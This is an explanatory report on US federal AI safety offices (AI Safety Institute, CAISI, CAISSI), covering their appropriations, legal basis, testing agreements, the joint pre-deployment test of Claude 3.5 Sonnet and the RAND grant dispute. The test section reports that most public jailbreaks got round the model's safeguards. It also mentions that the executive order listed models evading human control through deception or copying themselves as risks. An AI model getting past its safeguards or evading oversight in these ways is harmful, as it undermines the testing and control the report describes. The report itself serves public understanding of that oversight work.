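# Federal AI safety programmes in the United States: their funding, their legal form and why they were cut

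## How federal AI safety work is created, funded and cut

Since November 2023 the United States government has had a small office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The office, called "the center" here, began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the center, less than one per cent of NIST's budget. A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends. No statute created the center or protects it.

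News reports about the center, and about AI safety work at other agencies, use "cut" loosely. It can mean that an office lost money, staff or part of its job, and an office can lose one of these without losing the others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the federal government sets up and funds offices.

### What the work consists of

AI safety work in government comes down to four activities: testing models, writing voluntary standards, paying for research and advising other agencies.

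Testing, or model evaluation, measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks, and how well its safeguards hold. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* emphasizes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. American developers take part under voluntary agreements. The center also examines foreign models, and needs no agreement if the developer has put the model online for download. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

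A voluntary standard is advice on good practice that companies may ignore. In November 2026, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the center asked the public to comment on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help a person gets from an AI system with a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies began to write in place of "AI" after an executive order of September 2026.)

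Most of the research money comes from elsewhere. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research at universities, and its *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder in the field. The center develops test methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

None of this is regulation. The center does not license models, and it cannot fine a company or keep a product off the market.

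### Why NIST is the host

The Commerce Department includes the census, the patent office, the weather service, a bureau that enforces export controls, and NIST, which measures things and helps industry agree on how to measure them. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) describes NIST's role as promoting innovation and competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology.

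NIST is a reasonable home for AI safety work because that work depends on measurement. Whether a model can help with a cyberattack depends on the test, how hard the testers try and what they count as help, and two laboratories need a shared method before their answers mean much. The Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute* quotes Laurie Locascio, NIST's director when the institute began, as saying that it would develop "the measurement science needed" for safe and trustworthy AI. NIST also already had AI researchers. Its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), predates the center by six years, though the page's title is newer.

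Another reason is probably that companies are more willing to show an unreleased model to an agency that cannot punish them. The drawbacks are that the center depends on the companies' goodwill and is funded from the budget of an agency that works mostly on other things.

### How the money reaches an office

The budget cycle starts in the executive branch, well over a year before the money arrives. NIST drafts a request and sends it to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it and passes it to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The cycles overlap, and a timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST spending its fiscal 2026 money while waiting for Congress to act on its 2027 request and drafting its 2028 request.

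The law requires the president to send the combined budget request to Congress by the first Monday in February, but it often comes late. The request is not binding, and Riccard, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, calls it a set of recommendations.

Congress then writes its own bills. The House and the Senate each divide the work among twelve subcommittees, and each subcommittee drafts one bill (Saturno and Lynch, *The Appropriations Process*, 2023). NIST falls under the bill for Commerce, Justice and Science. Other members can ask the subcommittee for a specific amount of funding or for instructions to an agency. In spring 2026, for instance, House members asked for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI initiatives in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

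The full committee votes next, then the chamber. The House committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28, along party lines, according to Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026). Such a bill rarely becomes law unchanged, because both chambers must pass identical wording and ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, which usually requires support from both parties. Both chambers passed the fiscal 2026 bill by wide margins, and President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year it funded.

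An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a given sum. Congress usually writes it as a lump sum for a whole account. The 2026 act gives NIST's main research account $1,249,239,000, and its paragraphs on NIST do not mention the center (Congressional Record, 2026).

#### What "up to" means

The center's figure is in the explanatory statement, a separate document that the two Appropriations Committees negotiate to go with the final bill. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the 2026 statement, in which Congress wanted "no less than" $55 million to go to NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI.

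"No less than" sets a minimum, while "up to" sets a maximum without requiring any minimum. NIST could have complied with both by spending $3 million on the center and $60 million on the rest of its AI research. Accounts of the center's funding often omit this distinction. The Insights Association, a trade body, wrote that the 2024 act included $10 million "specifically" for the new institute, but Congress had written "up to" $10 million.

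The statement is also not law. The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Report Language* (2023) explains that such text does not bind an agency as a statute does, because Congress never enacts it. Agencies are still expected to comply, and mostly do, since the same committees decide next year's money. But the ban on spending less than Congress appropriated, or spending it on something else, applies only to what is in the act. For NIST's research account, that is the $1.25 billion total, not the center's share. This may be why Gates and Szakal could put the center's 2026 level at $11.0 million, slightly above the supposed ceiling.

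Congress treated earmarks, sums it directs to named outside projects, differently. The 2026 act reserves $405,331,366 of the same account for projects listed in a table in the explanatory statement, "in the amounts" given there, and forbids NIST to move the money to any other purpose. The act's reference to the table made it binding, so a university laboratory on that list had a firmer legal claim on NIST's money than NIST's own testing center.

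The last step is the spending plan, which shows how an agency will divide its lump sums. The 2026 agreement gave each agency 45 days from enactment to submit one to the appropriators. Gates and Szakal list the executive branch's review of that plan as a separate stage, so the administration reviews the spending again after Congress has approved it. According to Federal Budget IQ, however, the appropriators barred agencies from reducing any programme listed in the statement without the committees' approval, and required 45 days' notice of layoffs.

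### When Congress is late

Congress rarely passes all its regular spending bills before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. Saturno and Lynch count four years since fiscal 1977 in which it did, most recently for fiscal 1997. In the other years it has relied on continuing resolutions, which are stopgap laws that keep agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. An agency with neither a regular appropriation nor a continuing resolution must stop most of its work.

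A continuing resolution usually forbids new programmes and requires agencies to spend as sparingly as they can. This is a nuisance for an old laboratory with a settled staff, but a bigger problem for a young office that has to hire people and buy computing time, because its plans depend on a funding increase it has not received. Congress can include an exception, known as an "anomaly", but someone has to persuade it to do so.

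On 1 September 2026, for example, the House cleared a stopgap to run until 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The president had asked for $28 million for the center for the new fiscal year. At that rate, the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December would be worth about $5.5 million. At the old rate of $10 million, they are worth just under $2 million. These figures are rough because the stopgap sets a rate for the whole account, and because NIST's research money does not expire, so savings from earlier years can cover some of the shortfall. By the end of November Congress had still not finished its regular bills, and Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, quoted a Senate appropriator who expected another stopgap into February or March.

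A stopgap funding bill sometimes lasts all year. In March 2024 NIST requested $47.7 million more for AI research, standards and testing, a figure that the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025) cited in a coalition letter to the House. A year later Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution that kept the 2024 arrangement until September 2025, so the increase disappeared without anyone having to vote against it.

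### Created by decision or by statute

Congress decides separately whether to create a programme and whether to fund it. An authorization is a law that creates a body or programme and may set a ceiling on its later funding. It provides no money, and Congress can authorize a programme and then never fund it. Congress can also fund an activity it has not authorized. House and Senate rules presume that an authorization comes first, but these are the chambers' own rules, and Saturno and Lynch note that an appropriation for an unauthorized activity in effect serves as its own authorization.

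The center has operated in that gap. The Commerce Department set it up inside an agency that already had a statute, to do work under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, and Congress then put money towards it. An office of this kind can be undone as quickly as it is started. A president can revoke a predecessor's order, and a secretary can rename the office, rewrite its tasks or move it to another part of the department, all without a vote in Congress. The main obstacle to such changes is the set of conditions that appropriators place on reorganization.

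Federal AI programmes are easy to rename. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA explainer revised that November, cites the order as the reason NASA is changing its vocabulary. NIST edited its general AI page the day after the signing. The center's third name very likely also comes from the order.

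Congress can instead set an office's host agency and name by statute. The House Science Committee's text of H.R. 9363 provides that the Commerce secretary "shall establish" a center on AI in NIST within 60 days and names it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Once such a bill becomes law, the secretary cannot change the host or the name, and Congress would have to pass another law to abolish the center or move it out of NIST. Writing an existing office into statute is called codification. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill to do this in June 2026.

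Codification would not guarantee funding. Congress can still appropriate little or no money for a center established by statute, and the center can still lose its staff.

### Five things called cuts

- Less money appropriated: for fiscal 2024 Congress reduced NIST from $1.65 billion to $1.46 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, NIST Seeing Haircuts in FY2024 Spending Bill*, in the same bill that gave the AI Safety Institute its first money.
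- Less money requested: for fiscal 2026 the administration proposed taking $150 million from NIST's research and standards work, and Congress refused, according to a bill summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee.
- Fewer staff: the center lost people in early 2025, while its appropriation stayed level.
- A narrower mandate: since June 2025 the center's tests concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, and "safety" has gone from its name.
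- Less freedom to publish: in 2026 officials halted reports by the center.

An agency's appropriation can fall without reducing the money it has for its own work. NIST's research account dropped by $223 million, or 20.6 per cent, in fiscal 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025) attributes the whole drop to earmarks that Congress did not renew. NIST could not have spent that money on its own laboratories or on testing AI.

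Lowering an appropriation takes an act of Congress, but the president alone decides what to request. As long as the center has no statute, the executive branch can also shrink its staff, rewrite its mandate or withhold its reports without a vote in Congress.

| Name | In use |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to June 2025 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
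| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | In use by October 2026 |

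## The AI Safety Institute is founded by executive decision, 2023 to 2024

The executive branch founded the AI Safety Institute without an act of Congress, but Congress had assigned NIST work on AI nearly three years earlier. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as one division of a much larger defense act. According to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the US Code, the AI act created a new chapter on AI and added a section to the laws that govern NIST. That section required NIST to develop, within two years, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

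In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which any organization can use to identify and reduce the harm its AI systems might do. It is general enough to suit a bank's loan software or a hospital's scheduling system, and it leaves the testing to whoever runs the system. But ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and the White House soon wanted to know what the newest and largest models in particular could do. Nobody outside the companies that built them was in a good position to check.

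In July 2023 leading American AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The fullest insider account of how these led to the institute comes from Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who was its senior adviser from April 2024 to January 2025. According to Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, the companies agreed to let the government test their newest models before release. The tests would mainly cover biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and a model's ability to copy itself without human help. Reich was not in the negotiations, but doubted that they were difficult, because the companies stood to gain. The government still needed someone to design and run the tests, which Reich gave as the main reason for creating the institute.

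### The order of October 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In the text that the Federal Register printed as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), section 4.1 gave the Commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce:

- a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content;
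- a companion to NIST's existing guidance on secure software development;
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI can do, especially where it could cause harm, as in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws;
- testbeds, or facilities for running such tests, together with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.

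Much of this concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

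All five tasks were instructions to the government. The order's demands on companies were in section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defense. Developers of dual-use foundation models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their red-teaming. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The order did not require any company to hand over a model for testing or to get a good result before releasing it.

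The Commerce Department assigned the reporting rules to its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the guidance and testing to NIST. Different offices therefore handled the compulsory and voluntary parts of the policy from the start.

Section 4.1 of the order does not mention an institute. The Commerce Department announced one on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Vice President Kamala Harris were in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Britain had just announced its own institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) says the new institute would support the department's work under the order, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". It would also help develop safety standards and ways of authenticating AI-generated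 content, and give outside researchers places to run tests.

The institute's founding date is harder to identify than that of an office created by statute. Three months after the institute was announced, the U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* both that it "will be established" at NIST and that it "was established".

NIST met the 270-day deadline. On 26 July 2024 it published the final guidance on generative AI and secure software, along with a plan for working on AI standards abroad. The institute also published its own draft guidance on preventing the deliberate misuse of dual-use models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, and gave the public 45 days to comment.

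### A small unit inside NIST

Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director in February 2024. Kelly came from the White House's National Economic Council, where she had helped write the domestic parts of the executive order. Elham Tabassi, the NIST scientist who had led work on the risk framework, became chief technology officer.

More appointments followed in April. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* announced that Paul Christiano, the new head of AI safety, would design and run tests of frontier models, the most capable of the day, focusing on capabilities "of national security concern". Christiano had led a team at OpenAI that pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded a nonprofit, the Alignment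 Research Center, and launched one of the first efforts to test companies' models from outside. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline because he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50 per cent.

Reich, who started on the same day as Christiano, thought he was about the fifth person to join. At a team retreat that summer he counted 20 to 25 people. Stanford kept paying his salary, under a law that lets outside institutions lend staff to the government, and he joked that being free was one of his main qualifications. He recalled that the institute "never was congressionally authorized or funded" and lived on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Congress had indeed never authorized the institute, but it had allowed a sum for it in March 2024, so he somewhat overstated the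 lack of funding.

Britain's institute had started on a larger scale. In July 2024 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said it had a budget of £50 million a year, or about $65 million, and already had dozens of technical staff. He was interviewing Kelly for CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

Kelly compared the American institute to a startup. In May 2024 it published a strategy with three goals. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists them as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting the institutions that work on AI safety. The institute also opened an outpost in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly to recruit where AI researchers already lived.

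The institute had 20-odd staff, so it drew on a consortium of outside members, formed in February 2024. By the order's first anniversary, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members, including the main AI developers, universities, civil society groups, and companies in fields such as health care and finance. NIST had used consortia like this for decades. Members sat on task forces on subjects such as biosecurity and model safeguards, and commented on the institute's draft guidance and tests. The consortium gave the institute far more expertise than it could have hired, but the companies whose models it tested also helped shape its methods.

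### Access by agreement

The institute needed a separate agreement with each developer to get access to unreleased models, because the consortium did not provide it. It announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024.

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement set terms for the institute to receive the company's "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also allowed joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting safety improvements to the companies. Reich recalled detailed terms on how access would work and when the parties could share information about the tests.

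The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. They carried no penalties, unlike SB 1047, an AI safety bill then before California's governor, who later vetoed it. A developer could therefore decline to sign, or could sign and still keep back a particular model, allow too little time for proper tests, or read the findings and release the model unchanged. Kelly had told Allen in July that all the leading developers were committed to working with the institute on testing, but a month later the institute had only two agreements to announce. Agreements with other large developers came only after the institute had become CAISI.

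Reich thought the companies agreed to government testing out of plain self-interest. A company that let the government test its model could say it was not "grading our own homework", and would have some protection against liability if things went badly wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called third-party testing a "really important part of the AI ecosystem" in a statement that SC Media quoted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, preferred such testing to happen at the national level. OpenAI opposed the California bill, which was still awaiting a decision, so a federal arrangement without penalties probably looked attractive to the company.

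### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The first model that the American and British AI safety institutes (US AISI and UK AISI) tested jointly before release was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. UK AISI had already tested the previous version and shared its results with US AISI. On 19 November, the two institutes published a summary of their findings in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and a long technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

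The tests covered four domains: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and how well the model's safeguards held. Each institute ran its own tests. For comparison, the institutes gave many of the same tasks to the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, which were already on the market.

Some tests were simple questions and answers. In many others the model worked as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer. The testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model wrote out its reasoning and proposed an action, such as running a command. The software carried out that action on a sealed-off virtual machine, added the result to the record and sent everything back. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. Before the full run, staff tried the tests on a smaller set of tasks and fixed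 prompts or settings that were lowering the model's performance, since a badly built test could have made a capable model look weak.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | US | 57% | 48% |
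| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean very little. In the American cybersecurity test, the scores of 32.5 and 35 per cent represent 13 and 14 challenges out of 40. The formula in the technical report gives a standard error of about seven percentage points for scores like these.

The American institute published its biology results, but the British one chose not to. The Americans used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without extra tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from scientific papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat both the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences, a result that testing it only as a chatbot would have missed.

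The American institute tested the safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British institute also used private jailbreaks and found that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards. Both noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and that a company has other ways to prevent misuse besides these safeguards.

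The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement on whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had the model for a limited time, and they expected real users to find better techniques and more jailbreaks. They spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the model might have done better with a bigger budget. They had also tuned their agents for the two Claude models to be sure of noticing any dangerous jump in ability, and this may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

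The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, and Anthropic acknowledged the test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. The results became public four weeks after the release. That order suited a research partnership but would have been odd for a regulator. Reich worried that people would mistake the tests for government approval, and staff were "always at pains" to explain that the institute did not certify models as safe. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in December 2024.

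### Help from other agencies and other countries

A group of this size could not cover nuclear weapons, pathogens and cyberattacks alone, and much of the government's knowledge of these subjects is secret. On 20 November 2024 the institute announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce, and members were to contribute experts and equipment, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. Biden had signed a national security memorandum on AI the month before that called for this kind of cooperation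 across the government. TRAINS continued after the institute was renamed, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

That same week the institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies in San Francisco. The idea came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Italy and Germany signed the founding statement there and looked like possible members, but CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reported that the United States confirmed Kenya as the last member instead. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, which became the first chair. Kelly joked that the network would "bring the nerds together" after summits full of ministers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organizations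 in its mission statement.

Its first practical work was a trial of Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 405B by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make things up. According to NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, small differences in method could affect the results. Such differences matter to a company selling in ten countries, which would like one test to count in all of them. Kelly hoped the network would bring national tests closer together.

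China was not a member of the network, which TIME called notable. Reich saw a choice between basing the network on democracy and human rights, which would exclude China, and basing it on open science, which would admit any government willing to share its methods. A third option was to keep the basis vague and decide later.

The network still exists, but the United States no longer leads it. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, that members had removed "safety" from the network's name and that Britain would coordinate it. The United States was still a member when UK AISI (2026) described its recent work.

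### Why a voluntary body, and the objection to one

Kelly's main argument for staying out of regulation was that the technology moved too fast. She told Allen that existing regulators could deal with AI in lending or hiring, but that the underlying models were "so new and so dynamic" that her office had to be nimble. The order's reporting threshold illustrates her point. In July 2024 most models on the market had taken about 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold, but smaller models were improving in ways that surprised people. She named an earlier Sonnet model as one of them. The institute could test any model that looked much more capable than the last, whatever its size. The upgraded Sonnet may well have been too small for the compulsory rules.

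She also expected customers to give the voluntary guidance some force. Allen suggested that a bank's technology chief could ask an AI supplier whether it followed the institute's recommended practices, and Kelly agreed. She hoped the government would ask similar questions when buying AI. Raimondo added an economic argument at the San Francisco meeting: "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption." On this view, companies already wanted safe products, and the government could help with scientific methods and with knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that the companies lacked.

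Reich thought it healthy for democratic governments to regulate a technology only once it has matured. Until then, a public scientific body could supply lawmakers with facts and stay out of party politics as far as possible.

These are reasonable arguments, but the founders also had little choice. A president cannot give an agency new powers over private companies by executive order. Biden's order had to invoke a national defense law even to make developers report what they were doing, and the reporting rules were still unfinished nine months later. Licensing or compulsory testing would have needed an act of Congress.

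Anthropic had signed a voluntary agreement, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the San Francisco meeting that he supported making tests of advanced models mandatory, and urged care in how to do it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in 2026, says that nobody in the government or at the AI companies is "legally obliged to listen" to the center. But the lack of legal power does not fully explain the American center's weakness. According to the same article, Britain's institute has no direct regulatory powers either, yet it appears to have more influence within its government. It also has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

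Reich said in March 2025 that, to the best of his knowledge, no company had left the voluntary arrangement. This is only weak evidence that voluntary testing works, because no test had yet given a developer a strong reason to refuse the next one, such as a finding that would badly embarrass it or pressure it to delay a release.

The institute also depended on the president's support. When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the order's compulsory reporting scheme lost its legal basis. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not require the order, continued.

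## The first budgets: $10 million, a larger request and a dispute over grants

The AI Safety Institute had no appropriation for its first four months. President Biden had sent Congress his fiscal 2024 budget request in March 2023, well before the institute was announced. By November NIST was running on a continuing resolution, so the institute relied on what NIST and the Commerce Department could spare.

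NIST had little money to spare. For fiscal 2024, the House Appropriations Committee had proposed giving it $150.3 million less than the year before. NIST also had more work to do and few specialists in testing advanced models. Paying outside researchers was one way to address this, but NIST's first attempt to do so led to a dispute with Congress.

### The research grants and RAND

On 2 November 2023, the day after the Commerce Department announced the institute, NIST staff told House Science Committee aides that the agency intended to make AI safety research grants to two outside groups. A spokesperson for Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, later described the conversation to Politico, saying that NIST planned to award the grants without any apparent competition or public notice (*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*). NIST did not mention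 the grants at its public listening session about the institute on 17 November or at its briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

Three Republicans and three Democrats wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, on 14 December. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023) lists them as Lucas, the senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees: Mike Collins, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Foushee herself. They criticised NIST for lacking transparency and failing to announce a competition.

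They also doubted the quality of the research NIST might fund, writing that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy", offer no evidence for their claims and disagree about basic definitions. They expected NIST to hold any recipient to the scientific standards that apply to other federally funded research, and said the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right".

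The letter did not name the two groups. Two unnamed people, an AI researcher and an AI policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that one group was the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the federal government since the 1940s. The letter also contained a hint, since one footnote cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Lucas's spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and did not identify the other group.

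The press coverage focused largely on who funded RAND. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. It was a leading funder of causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many in the movement consider the risk of an AI catastrophe one of the world's most important problems. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior scientists, Jeff Alstott, had ties to the movement.

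Critics quoted by Politico thought that effective altruists exaggerated such risks, and suspected that the movement's links to leading AI companies served to hold back their competitors or to distract regulators from harms AI was already causing. The unnamed policy specialist objected more narrowly that researchers worried about human extinction had no benchmarks and so did not practise measurement science, which is NIST's purpose. Rumman Chowdhury, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, welcomed the letter as a sign that Congress had noticed "how much measurement matters".

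A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". The spokesperson would not say whether NIST staff had told the committee about a partnership with RAND, but promised that NIST would work openly and keep its scientific independence. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about the partnership, but it defended its part in writing Biden's executive order. Its spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results.

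The committee had a strong case on procedure. NIST did not defend making an award without competition, and its mention of a competitive process suggests it had at least begun to retreat from the plan. The scientific complaint is harder to judge. The field did lack agreed benchmarks in 2023, but that was a large part of the case for creating an institute to develop them, and some research on biological weapons cannot safely be published in full.

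The argument about funders was the weakest of the three. It rested partly on anonymous sources, one of whom worked for a company with its own interest in federal AI policy. The money also had broader uses than the coverage implied. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift in October 2023 to be spent at Matheny's discretion, which he divided among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a center for China studies and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. Still, before public money follows, a committee can fairly ask about a funder that supports both a think tank and a particular view of AI risk.

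The dispute became more partisan the next year. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz argued that RAND had played an "outsized role" in the executive order, especially the section that gave NIST its tasks, and that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress the month before. RAND had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also pointed out that Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic, whose models the institute had just arranged to test, and asked RAND to list every federal grant and contract it had received since January 2021 that concerned AI or misinformation. The House letter had asked NIST to choose its research partners more carefully, but Cruz objected to NIST's safety standards themselves, which he treated as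 "woke" and as part of a plan to control speech.

### Up to $10 million, from NIST's existing funds

Half of the House members who had questioned the grants in the December letter later asked for more money for the institute. On 22 February 2024, Stevens and Obernolte asked the House appropriators for an "additional" $10 million to establish it, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Lofgren also signed the request. Four senators, two from each party, had made a similar request in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024).

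Congress passed the fiscal 2024 act in March. The negotiators' explanatory statement allowed NIST "up to" $10 million for the institute, wording they used again for 2026. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called the $10 million a "strong down payment", according to Kowatek's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million*. The four senators were also pleased. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, NIST would use the money to hire experts in red-teaming and capability testing, support a joint research center and run the consortium.

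Stevens, however, told FedScoop in July that she had asked for an additional $10 million, "which wasn't granted". She and the senators were describing the same law, and both could be right. In NIST's budget slides from June 2024, Christopher Szakal, then acting head of its program coordination office, wrote that NIST would "reprogram" up to $10 million of its research money for the institute. Congress had let NIST spend this money on the institute but had not added it to NIST's budget, so it had to come from other NIST research in a year when total funding for that research was falling.

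These are NIST's figures, in millions of dollars, from NIST's *FY 2025*, a summary of the request for the following year:

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Request for fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0 |
| Repairs and maintenance | 130.0 | 87.8 | 133.2 |
| Major renovation | 0 | 0 | 178.3 |
| Earmarks for outside construction | 332.3 | 80.2 | 0 |
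| Manufacturing programmes | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| Total | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 |

The total fell by $167.3 million, or 10.3 per cent. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (2024) put the cut at nearly 12 per cent. NIST's table leaves out one-time supplemental money for fiscal 2023, which may explain the difference.

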